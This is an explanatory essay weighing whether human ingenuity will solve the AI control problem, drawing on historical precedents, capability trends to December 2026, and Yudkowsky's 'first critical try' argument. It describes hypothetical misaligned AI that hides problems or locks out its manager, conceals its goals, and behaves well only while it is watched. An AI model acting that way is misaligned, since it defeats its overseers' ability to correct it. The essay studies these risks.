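# Whether human ingenuity can be relied on to solve the AI control problem, and how far off strong AI is

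## The two reassurances and the terms they use

The control problem in artificial intelligence (AI) is how to make sure that AI systems at least as capable as people do what people want and stay open to correction. People who worry about it often hear one of two replies. The argument from ingenuity is that humanity's long record of solving hard problems is good reason to expect a solution to this one in time. The argument from distance is that AI strong enough to be dangerous is so far off that its risks need little attention now.

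The claim that human ingenuity will solve the control problem in time is separate from the claim that strong AI is far off. An engineer might expect human-level AI within three years and still trust colleagues to have the safeguards ready. A skeptic might think the control problem is hopeless but not worry about it, because they expect strong AI to be a century away. The two claims can even conflict. Anyone who counts on strong AI staying out of reach is betting against human ingenuity, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell has remarked, while the first claim relies on it. The first claim also depends on timing, since nobody can say whether researchers will finish in time without some idea of how much time they have.

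Someone can make either argument and still accept that the problem exists, but some critics deny that it does, or come close. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that very intelligent machines will have no drive to preserve themselves unless someone programs it in. If LeCun is right, there is much less to solve, and it matters less when strong AI arrives. His claim is about how machines will behave, so it needs different evidence from a claim about human problem-solving or a forecast of when strong AI will arrive.

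### The control problem and alignment

Suppose a hospital has an AI system manage its front desk and asks it to cut the average time that patients wait, counted from the moment a clerk registers each patient. The average falls fastest if clerks register people late, so patients queue outside in the cold while the number on the manager's screen improves. The software has no bug and is meeting the target it was given, but the hospital chose the wrong target.

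A manager would notice the queue within a day and change the target. A system capable enough to predict that change would be a bigger problem, because it would still be optimizing the old target and would score better if the change never happened. It might hide the queue from the manager or lock the manager out of the settings. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, traces this danger to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people fix an objective and the machine optimizes it. The standard model works in Go, where the rules define winning completely. In the wider world, Russell argues, people have very little chance of writing down everything they care about, and a highly competent machine may act in advance to stop anyone from interfering with its objective. He compares this to stories in which a genie grants three wishes and the third is always to undo the first two, though people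 may not be able to undo an objective they have given to a machine more capable than they are.

Alignment is the part of the control problem that involves giving an AI system the goals its makers intend. In the hospital, an aligned system would try to get sick people seen sooner, whatever the registration clock showed. The rest of the control problem is what to do if alignment fails, or if people cannot tell whether it has succeeded. They can monitor the system, limit what it can access, and keep the ability to switch it off. Some researchers now use "AI control" to mean only these safeguards. The broader sense suits the two reassurances better, because a person who says "we'll figure it out" rarely cares which method succeeds.

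A working method would not be enough either. Russell writes that even if researchers learn to build provably beneficial machines, someone still has to make sure that nobody deploys any other kind. He thinks consensus on good design is achievable, since early failures would hurt whole industries and give them a motive to set standards. He is more pessimistic about enforcement, because he sees no grounds for optimism in the record on malware, a much smaller version of the same problem. So predicting that people will solve the control problem means predicting both that somebody will find a method that works on systems more capable than people and that everybody who builds such a system will use it.

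### Strong AI, general AI and superintelligence

"Strong AI" began as a term in the philosophy of mind. The American philosopher John Searle introduced it in 1980 for the view that a computer running the right program would literally have a mind and understand things. "Weak AI" was the more modest view that computers are useful tools for studying minds. Searle argued against strong AI with a thought experiment called the Chinese room. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions and get back fluent answers. The person understands none of it, and Searle concluded that a computer following a program understands nothing either.

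Engineers and forecasters came to use "strong AI" differently, to mean AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive work. This sense describes what a system can do and leaves open whether it is conscious. The control problem also concerns capability rather than consciousness. If the Chinese room produced working plans for breaking into a bank, the bank would have the same problem whether or not anything in the room understood them. Russell similarly argues that people give misaligned machines the objectives that cause harm, so the danger does not depend on a machine becoming conscious and forming its own wishes.

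General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is another name for strong AI in the capability sense. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in a discussion of automated weapons production, and the AI researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularized it from about 2002. It contrasts with narrow AI, such as a program that can only play chess. Russell defines a general-purpose system as one that could quickly learn to perform at a high level in any task environment where people, or groups of people, perform well. Surveys of researchers use other definitions, and the choice of definition affects the dates researchers predict.

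Superintelligence is a further step, to AI far more capable than the best people in virtually every field, though the step may be short. An AI's abilities do not improve together the way a schoolchild's tend to. Russell notes that a search engine remembers very well but cannot plan, while a chess program plans very well but cannot remember. He therefore expects no single moment at which AI passes human intelligence. By the time a system is competent in every area, its speed and memory will almost certainly have put it far ahead of people in many of them.

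### How the debate developed

The worry is about as old as the computer. In a 1951 lecture in Manchester, the mathematician Alan Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and that at some stage people should expect them "to take control." In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described how this might happen. A machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design its own successor. Good called the runaway result an "intelligence explosion." Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. That proviso contains an early form of the argument from ingenuity, in which the machine, rather than people, works out how to control it.

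The argument from distance is strong because AI researchers have predicted strong AI too early before, and for decades anyone who said it was not coming soon was right. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. They did not, and after two rounds of disappointment many researchers stopped making predictions. John McCarthy, another founder, told a newspaper in 1977 that general AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project" and would take between five and 500 years.

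The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the control problem to a wide audience with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that a superintelligent system could outmaneuver people wherever its goals conflicted with theirs, and might conceal those goals until nobody could stop it. The same year, the roboticist Alan Winfield made the argument from distance in *The Guardian*, writing that the gap between current computing and human-level AI was as wide as the gap between current spaceflight and travel faster than light. Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* combined the warning about superintelligence with a proposal that engineers build machines that remain uncertain about what people want and so have a reason to defer to them.

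People could worry about control without believing that strong AI was close. As late as 2022 Russell wrote that the field still needed conceptual breakthroughs, that nobody could predict when they would come, and that hopes of getting there with more data and computing power seemed "overly optimistic." Opinion shifted quickly after that. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's systems, lowered his estimate for the arrival of general-purpose AI from 20–50 years to 20 years or less. That year hundreds of AI experts and public figures signed a one-sentence statement placing the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Some researchers dismissed the danger as science fiction because they thought general AI was not coming any time soon.

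### What AI can do as of December 2026

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities published a certificate that it is correct, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof. Understanding the proof will take longer. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages and notes that the checks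 establish the result without explaining it. Alpöge had guided Claude for months, whereas most of the 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt each.

AI ability in software is usually measured by how long a task would take a skilled person. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, a report on new measurements by the nonprofit evaluator METR, Faisal (2026) writes that the best AI models now complete tasks of about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Cotra (2026) recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the longest measured figure in January was about five hours, at a 50% success rate. The comparison is rough because METR has since added much longer tasks to its test suite. Research work shows a similar change. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described systems that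 carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still choose the priorities and judge the results.

AI performance is also strikingly uneven. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that inside OpenAI, agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help and failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models.

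The same generation of models can finish a week's work on a test and fail at an afternoon's work in the office, partly because of how the tests are designed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes most of its original tasks as self-contained, with clear success criteria that a computer can score. Task lengths are based on how long the work takes people who are new to the project, as a freelancer would be. Office work depends on background knowledge and on other people, and a computer often can't score it. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the mismatch is large enough to discredit the popular forecasts. By his comparison, task lengths extrapolated from METR's benchmark at an 80% success rate are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured in-house. That is good evidence against using a benchmark score to judge what a model can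 do in a job, but weaker evidence about whether models are improving, since both kinds of measurement show improvement.

AI models are still weak at tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and that its staff found none of the designs useful. METR did rate the newest models "borderline above the bar" on such work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Training by trial and reward works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and code, and is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction. This matters for the argument from ingenuity because designing good tests of AI systems is part of the work on control, and a machine that can prove the Riemann hypothesis will not necessarily be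 much help with that work.

### Four questions

How much comfort either reassurance offers depends on four questions. The first is whether the record of human ingenuity is relevant here, or whether people solved their earlier problems in ways that would not be possible with a dangerous AI system, such as failing many times first. The second is whether researchers are on course to solve the control problem, judging by their progress so far. The third is how near strong AI is, and how well anyone can know. The fourth is whether people would use the extra time if strong AI is decades away.

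## The argument from human ingenuity and the historical record behind it

People rarely write the argument from ingenuity out in steps. It appears in newspaper columns, manifestos and interviews, usually as a list of past scares that came to nothing. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, noticed something similar about skepticism toward AI risk in general. The press covers it widely and academic journals hardly treat it, so they rebuilt three of the popular arguments as premises and conclusions. The same treatment turns the argument from ingenuity into this:

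1. People have repeatedly solved problems that others forecast would end in disaster.
2. The control problem is like those problems in the ways that matter.
3. People will apply enough skilled effort to it in time.
4. So people will probably solve it.

The conclusion is qualified by "probably," so one failure in the historical record does not refute it. In premise 3, "enough" has to mean something like "as much effort, as early, as people gave the problems they did solve," which anyone can check. If it meant enough to solve the problem, the premise would already contain the conclusion and the historical record would add nothing.

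### Who makes the argument

The Indian columnist Swaminathan Aiyar comes closest to the bare version of this argument. In The Economic Times' *Why I am an Opt’AI’mist* (2025), he compares warnings of extinction from AI to earlier warnings of resource scarcity and nuclear winter, which did not come true, and to early fears about genetic engineering. Aiyar accepts that AI brings new problems such as disinformation, but he expects human creativity to cope. Nuclear winter is an odd example because climate scientists forecast it as the result of a nuclear war, in which smoke from burning cities would block the sun. No such war has happened, so nobody knows whether they were right.

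The American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen makes a much larger claim in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), that more technology can solve any material problem, including problems that technology itself creates. He too lists examples, including the Green Revolution in farming for starvation, electric lighting for darkness and vaccines for pandemics. When he writes about AI directly, he denies the problem, as LeCun does, rather than trusting people to solve it. Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) calls the idea that AI will decide to kill people a category error, because AI is code that people own and control, with no more wants than a toaster.

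In his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that AI is like any other technology, which engineers develop in small steps, test before use and keep adjusting for safety. He points out that deaths from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, because governments and engineers studied accident statistics and changed their rules and designs. That is impressive evidence for a culture of safety, but this method depends on learning from accidents, and the first run of an AI system able to do worldwide harm may leave no one alive to learn from it.

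Pinker also thinks that the usual stories of misaligned AI refute themselves, because they require people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it, and a machine that can rewire brains but cannot grasp what its makers meant. His point about testing has some force. His point about misunderstanding is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim in the same essay that being smart is not the same as wanting something. If goals are separate from intelligence, a machine could understand its makers' intentions and still not share them. The hospital system in the earlier example might know that the manager cares about sick people and still go on optimizing the clock.

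Other writers appeal to market incentives. Freethink's *The AI vibe shift* argues that people make technology safe as they build it, because otherwise nobody would use it. Nobody would buy a fast car that sometimes blew up, or that turned right when the driver steered left. This incentive already pushes AI companies to fix faults that annoy their customers. It works less well on faults that customers don't notice or that harm somebody else.

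The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold a related but more careful view. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. They warn that drastic measures against uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. They do not predict that people will learn to control a superintelligence, and they say they do not know what comes after the period they describe.

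The mathematician John von Neumann considered the same hope in 1955. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, quotes him asking whether people could adjust to dangerous technology "with the necessary speed." Von Neumann's most hopeful answer was that humanity had faced similar tests before and seemed to come through them, "after varying amounts of trouble." Nielsen, a physicist by training, agrees that people have done surprisingly well so far, but he trusts the record less for superintelligence because it could make new problems arise faster.

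### Soluble, solved eventually, solved in time

Von Neumann's worry about speed is easy to overlook because "we'll solve it" can mean only that a solution exists, or that people will find it eventually. The reassuring claim is that they will find it and use it before the harm is done.

The physicist David Deutsch is the best-known defender of the claim that solutions exist. Deutsch (2007) argues in *About Whether Solutions in General Are Possible* that solutions are always possible, since no law of physics limits how far human improvement can go. He is careful not to predict success, though people sometimes cite him as if he did. In *The Bright Side*, an extract from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch calls optimism a way of explaining failure. When people try to improve things and fail, it is because they "did not know enough, in time." This view is compatible with expecting a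 catastrophe next year.

Smallpox shows how far apart the three claims can be. The disease was always beatable, because nothing in nature ruled out a vaccine, and the English physician Edward Jenner demonstrated one in 1796. Smallpox still killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century alone, before the World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980. Andreessen's line about vaccines and pandemics is true as a statement about what people can eventually do, but those deaths came more than a century after the vaccine was invented.

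Solving a problem eventually is enough when delay does little harm, as when mathematicians take another century to settle a conjecture. A solution to the control problem would be useless if it came after a misaligned system had done irreversible damage, so premise 1 supports the conclusion only if the past successes came in time.

### The wager over five metals

Aiyar's example of ingenuity is a bet between Paul Ehrlich and Julian Simon that appears in most textbooks of environmental economics. Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that population growth would outrun food and other resources. He later said he would take even money that England would not exist in the year 2000. Simon, an economist, called people "the ultimate resource" and expected resources to keep up with population growth. In 1980 he challenged Ehrlich to choose any raw materials and bet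 that they would become more expensive.

Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. The two sides signed a contract on October 6, 1980. On paper they bought $200 worth of each metal at that September's prices. If the basket cost more ten years later, after inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if it cost less, Ehrlich would pay. World population grew by more than 800 million during the decade, and all five metals became cheaper in real terms. Ehrlich's check to Simon, dated October 11, 1990, was for $576.07. Pooley and Tupy (2020), in *Luck or Insight?*, put the real fall in the basket's price at 36%. (The check is more than 36% of $1,000 because it was in 1990 dollars, and US consumer prices had risen by nearly 60%.)

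Later analyses suggest that Simon's win was partly luck. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) points out that nickel and chromium had become only slightly cheaper, and that both would have counted for Ehrlich if the bet had ended in 1989. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, replayed the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of them. The decade of the real bet was among the fifteen worst for him.

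In response, Pooley and Tupy divided each metal's price by the hourly pay of a blue-collar worker, which gives the price in hours of work. A metal whose price stays the same while wages double has become easier to afford. They also removed war years, because the original contract canceled the bet if the United States was at war just before it ended.

| Who counted | Ten-year periods | Price measured in | Simon wins |
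|---|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | 99, from 1900 to 2008 | dollars after inflation | 38.4% |
| Pooley and Tupy | 110, from 1900 to 2019 | hours of work | 54.2% |
| Pooley and Tupy, without war years | 73 | hours of work | 69.9% |

Everyone in this dispute used the same five metals and the same US Geological Survey prices, but estimates of Simon's chances range from well under half to more than two thirds, depending on the periods counted and the units used. Excluding the wars is the hardest change to defend in a test of ingenuity, because wars are among the things people have to cope with.

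The long-run record is better evidence than any single decade, and it supports Simon. Our World in Data found that the real prices of the five metals are close to their 1900 levels, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel. The famines Ehrlich expected also did not arrive on the scale he described. Premise 1 is therefore well supported for resources.

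Simon's explanation of the result is more useful here than the result itself. When a material becomes scarce, its price rises, which gives people a reason to use less, recycle, look for new supplies and invent substitutes. The Daily Omnivore's *Simon–Ehrlich Wager* (2013) quotes Simon as writing that many inventors fail, but "at cost to themselves." No equivalent price rises as AI systems become harder to supervise, and a company that fails to control a dangerous system may harm everyone, not only itself.

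Simon was selective about his bets. Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider later offered him a second wager on fifteen trends, including global temperature, carbon dioxide in the air, and the area of tropical forest. Simon declined because he considered these indirect measures of human welfare, like betting on the state of the track instead of the runners' times. He would have lost on eleven of the fifteen. Several of the trends concern things that nobody owns or sells, so his mechanism has little effect on them. In 1996 he did bet that timber would get cheaper over five years, and he paid up early when he was clearly losing. According to Econlib's *A Longer Term Simon-Ehrlich Bet*, he had always admitted that he could lose the metals bet too.

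### Disasters that people worked to avert, and some they did not

Millions of people solved the problem in the metals market without meaning to, but the year 2000 problem, or Y2K, took deliberate work. To save memory, early programmers had stored years as two digits, so many computers would have read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs, and on January 1, 2000, very little broke. Skeptics noted afterward that Italy and Russia had spent far less and fared about as well, so some of the money was probably unnecessary. Still, engineers had found and fixed real faults. Unlike people working on AI, they knew exactly when the deadline was and could test a repair by setting a computer's clock forward.

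The ozone layer is a better precedent, because the problem was global and the remedy needed a treaty. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that shields living things from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed the warning. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which cut production of the gases. Scientists expect ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040. People averted most of the harm, but the treaty came thirteen years after the first warning, and only after the hole had appeared.

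People understood the danger of leaded gasoline decades before they stopped using it. General Motors engineers discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. Several workers who made the compound died of lead poisoning in 1924, and public-health scientists warned the following year that exhaust would poison everyone else. The United States finished removing lead from fuel for cars in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded fuel for cars, stopped in 2021. Engineers in the 1920s already knew that ethanol also prevented knocking, so none of the delay was due to a missing invention. The market didn't help either, because the drivers who liked the fuel were exposing other people to the lead.

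Fusion power is the reverse case, where there has been plenty of will but no working solution on schedule. In 1955, the physicist Homi Bhabha told a United Nations conference that people would control fusion within twenty years. Andreessen's manifesto still describes it as "coming" 68 years later. Fusion shows that talented people can work on a well-defined problem for three generations without solving it, and that their estimates along the way can be badly off.

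Computer security is closer to the control problem than copper supply or ozone depletion is, because somebody is trying to defeat the solution. A study for the US Air Force described a basic weakness called the buffer overflow in 1972. A program accepts more data than it has room for, the excess spills into neighboring memory, and an attacker can use the spill to plant commands. In 1988 a self-spreading program used this method to disable thousands of computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time. In 2019 Microsoft reported that memory errors, which include buffer overflows, still accounted for about 70% of the security flaws it fixed each year. Defenders have invented many protections over those decades, but attackers study each one and look for a way around it.

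### Sleepwalk bias

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to past population figures and calculated that the world would end on Friday, November 13, 2026. DeGeurin (2026) revisited the forecast a month before that date in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*. On the curve, world population is roughly 180 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026, so it becomes infinite when no years are left. The formula gives about 2.7 billion people for 1960, close to the true figure of 3 billion. For 2016 it gives about 17 billion, when the real number was about 7.5 billion, because it did not account for people starting to have smaller families.

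In 2016, the philosopher Stefan Schubert named this kind of error "sleepwalk bias", the tendency to underestimate how much people will do to avoid a disaster they can see coming. His examples include Karl Marx's expectation that the ruling classes would do nothing to prevent a revolution, and forecasts about environmental collapse and Y2K. He suggests that the bias arises partly because extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it. He also suggests that forecasters confuse predictions, meaning what they would bet on, with warnings about what will happen if nobody acts.

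If people who study AI risk share the bias, their estimates are too high. Schubert calls this one consideration that others may outweigh. He thinks humanity can still sleepwalk into disaster, and is more likely to when people cannot observe the danger in time or cannot act once they see it. Researchers on existential risk may also have noticed the bias, and may even have overcorrected for it. Nobody has drawn a fair sample of past warnings and counted how they turned out, so the examples on either side are hand-picked. The Second World War and the collapse of major fisheries, for example, both followed plenty of warnings.

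One remedy is to make forecasts conditional. Unfolding Atlas' *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends giving one probability of disaster if society does not respond and another if it does. Some of the wide disagreement about AI risk may come from people silently assuming different responses. A reader's comment on that post adds that some forecast always stays correct after its announcement, as long as the true probability changes smoothly with the announced one. If *p* is the probability of disaster that a trusted forecaster announces, and *f(p)* is the true probability once people have heard it, that forecast is a value at which *f(p)* = *p*.

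Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true risk after a forecast of *p* is announced is *f(p)* = 0.6 − 0.5*p*. A forecaster who announces a 60% risk frightens people into action, which lowers the true risk to 30% and makes the forecaster look like an alarmist. One who announces 10% reassures people, and the true risk is 55%. Only a forecast of 40% remains correct once announced. Schubert's bias is the first forecaster's error, overestimating the risk. "Human ingenuity will handle it" is the second kind of forecast, which underestimates the risk because it reassures people.

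### What survivors can see, and what confidence does

Ehrlich never accepted that the metals bet meant anything. The Daily Omnivore quotes him comparing Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says how well things are going as he passes the tenth floor. The analogy is unfair to Simon on metals, because a century of prices supports him. It is a stronger objection to anyone who cites humanity's survival so far as evidence that it will continue.

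In a hypothetical set of worlds, some are safe, with a 1% chance of human extinction each century, and others are dangerous, with a 50% chance. After five centuries, people survive in about 95% of the safe worlds and about 3% of the dangerous ones. Historians in every surviving world find the same record of five centuries without an extinction, so they cannot tell from that record alone which kind of world they live in. Some philosophers reply that being alive at all is evidence for the safe kind, since more of those worlds have historians, but this is still disputed.

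Survivorship bias affects fewer cases than people sometimes suppose. If tin had run short, or computers had failed in January 2000, plenty of people would have survived to record it. The bias matters for dangers that might have left no survivors, above all nuclear war. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm. Anyone who counts the Cold War as a success for ingenuity has to decide how much the outcome depended on his guess.

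The lists are also selective in a more ordinary way. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs objected, in his annotations to Andreessen's essay on AI, that anything looks good in a list of its successes that leaves out the failures. Andreessen concedes that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, but does not list them. Jacobs asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted harm from a new technology, and where such people appear in the archive of past panics that Andreessen recommends. The scientists who warned about lead in 1925 did predict harm correctly.

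Confidence that people will solve a problem can also reduce the effort they put into solving it. Molina and Rowland did not assume that somebody else would look after the ozone layer, and the programmers who repaired the banks' computers in 1998 were paid by managers who were worried. Under Premise 3, people will behave like that again, but those who find the argument convincing have less reason to. Schubert makes the same point against his own idea, noting that if pessimistic predictions can defeat themselves, optimistic ones can too. Clark (2025), in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, compares AI to a creature in a dark room and writes that "you are guaranteed to lose if you believe the creature isn't real." Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes himself in the essay as reluctant to reach this view. He is also an optimist and thinks that admitting the danger gives people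 a chance to tame it.

Alarm can also do harm. When Ehrlich died, a leading scientific journal called him a visionary. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, objected that his vision had included pressing the Indian government to sterilize men who already had several children, with American helicopters and surgical instruments to help. People who took his false forecast seriously had a reason to support cruel policies. The record of failed predictions is therefore a good reason to examine drastic remedies closely, even for those who think the warning about AI is sound.

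### Choosing the reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases someone uses to estimate the chance of a new one. The bet over metals showed how much the choice of reference class matters when the data are excellent. The data for the control problem are poor, and a small example shows how the choice affects an estimate in that situation.

Of twelve disasters that people forecast, seven were averted, meaning that people escaped most of the harm: metal shortages, the mass famines that Ehrlich expected, the population doomsday of 2026, Y2K, the loss of the ozone layer, runaway accidents in genetic engineering, and, so far, nuclear war. The other five were not averted: the Second World War, lead poisoning from gasoline, the collapse of the Newfoundland cod fishery in 1992, computer crime, and the COVID-19 pandemic, which epidemiologists had warned about in general terms for years.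 The list is illustrative, and a different author would choose other cases.

| Reference class | Cases from the list | Averted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecast disasters | all twelve | 7 of 12 | 58% |
| Problems with a deadline, after which a remedy comes too late | famine, Y2K, ozone, world war, cod, COVID-19 | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| Problems with an intelligent opponent | nuclear war, world war, computer crime | 1 of 3 | 33% |

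The estimate falls by almost half from the top row to the bottom one, but the bottom estimate is very fragile. It rises to 67% if computer crime counts as a success because banks and shops run online in spite of it. The one success already in that row is also unusual, since the Soviet and American governments both wanted to avoid a nuclear war. Classes that more closely resemble the control problem contain fewer cases. Someone who thinks the problem has both a deadline and an opponent is left with only the Second World War, and one case is too few to support an estimate.

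Which row fits depends on what a misaligned AI system would be like. If Pinker is right that AI is a technology like any other, it will have faults but will not resist repair, and the top rows are the fair comparison. A system that foresees its overseers' corrections and works around them belongs with the attackers and enemy governments in the bottom row. Choosing a row therefore requires taking a position on premise 2. The historical record provides decent evidence that people often respond to danger better than forecasters expect, but it cannot show that a capable AI system is the kind of danger they have handled well.

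## Whether the control problem can be solved by trial and error

Engineers rarely get a new machine right the first time. They build it, see how it breaks, work out why and build it again. People who expect human ingenuity to solve the control problem mostly expect it to work this way, so their view depends largely on whether anyone can safely learn from the failures of a very capable AI system.

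### How airliners became safe

Commercial aviation is probably the best-documented success of trial and error. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* reports a passenger's chance of dying on a flight, using figures from Arnold Barnett, an MIT professor who has tracked airline safety for decades.

| Years | Chance of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
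| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

Flying became about 39 times safer over the period. The risk fell by roughly 7% a year, halving every decade. Barnett credits better technology, such as collision-avoidance systems, along with pilot training and the work of regulators and crash investigators.

The first jet airliner, the British Comet, is a good example of how the industry learned. It entered service in 1952. In January 1954 a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing 35 people. Engineers guessed at possible causes, made dozens of changes and let the fleet fly again in March. About two weeks later another broke up, killing 21. Investigators then put a whole fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure inside it, as repeated flights would, until it tore open at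 the corner of a window. Repeated pressurization had cracked the metal, and designers of later airliners used that finding.

The manufacturer had tested for this problem. A section of cabin had survived 18,000 simulated flights, but the two aircraft that broke up had made only about 1,290 and 900. Engineers had earlier put the same section under much higher pressure, which happened to strengthen the metal around its windows. They tested carefully but got a misleading result because the section differed from the real aircraft in a way they had not thought important.

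LeCun expects AI to become safe much as jets did. He told the BBC, in a remark quoted by TechSpot, that asking how to make human-level AI safe is like asking someone in 1930, before the turbojet was invented, how to make one safe. In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, he said that reliable airliners had taken decades of careful engineering, and that nobody would have put a thousand people on the first transatlantic jet without testing it. TIME's editors added a note that thousands of passengers had died during this process of trial and error.

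In a passage quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, LeCun writes that getting AI slightly wrong may harm some people, as cars and airplanes have, "but will not wipe out humanity." His comparison depends on that assumption, because people can learn from a failure only if someone survives it. The two Comet crashes, for example, made flying safer because investigators were alive to recover the wreckage from the sea.

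The comparison also assumes there will be enough time. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, warns in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that AI is advancing faster than markets and institutions adapt, so nobody can rely on them alone to make it safe. Airlines halved their death rate about once a decade, while the length of software task that AI models can complete has recently been doubling more than three times a year.

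### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest researchers on AI alignment, argued in 2022 that trial and error will fail when it matters most. His argument has roughly five steps:

1. People can learn from an AI system's failure only if they survive it.
2. Beyond some level of capability, a misaligned system could kill everyone. The first critical try is the first time anyone runs a system like that.
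3. Researchers therefore have to develop and test their methods on weaker systems.
4. Methods that work on weaker systems may not work on the first system capable of killing everyone.
5. Nobody can avoid the problem by building only weak systems, because somebody else will eventually build a strong one.

If all five are right, the methods have to work the first time, under conditions in which nobody has been able to test them.

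Most of the dispute is about step 4. Yudkowsky defends it by arguing that a more capable system has options a weaker one lacks. A weak system might behave well because its overseers would catch it misbehaving, and that reason disappears once it can defeat them. Some faults may also be absent from weaker systems, and others may come back after training has seemed to remove them. In both respects the weaker system would be like the Comet's test section, which passed because it differed from the aircraft that people flew in.

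Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they call it the gap between before and after. One of their examples, which a reader quotes in the discussion of *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, is about a co-worker named Bob. Someone thinking of making Bob dictator of the country might first make him mock dictator of a town to see whether he abuses his power. But Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up, so his good behavior there reveals little about what he would do with an army.

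Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes get things right the first time. Some space probes, for example, have worked even though nobody could repair them after launch. But the engineers had well-tested theories of how the probes would behave in space, and Yudkowsky and Soares think AI researchers have nothing comparable for predicting how a system's goals will change as it becomes more capable.

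Yudkowsky thinks the control problem can be solved. He imagines a textbook from a century in the future, full of simple methods that work, and guesses that people who had it could build an aligned superintelligence in about six months. He thinks researchers would find those methods themselves if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, on the book's website, he and Soares say they are more optimistic than most people about nuclear power, biotechnology and many other technologies. They think people could learn to build a safe superintelligence too, given "a lot more time." So they agree with Deutsch that solutions exist, but doubt that people will find this one in time.

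### The steam engine as a test case

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a scale of how hard alignment might be. A problem about as hard as building the steam engine sits near the easy end, and one as hard as the Apollo moon landings sits further along. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, has written that if the company only has to train away easily detectable bad behavior, the problem is at the easy end and Anthropic is "very much up to that challenge."

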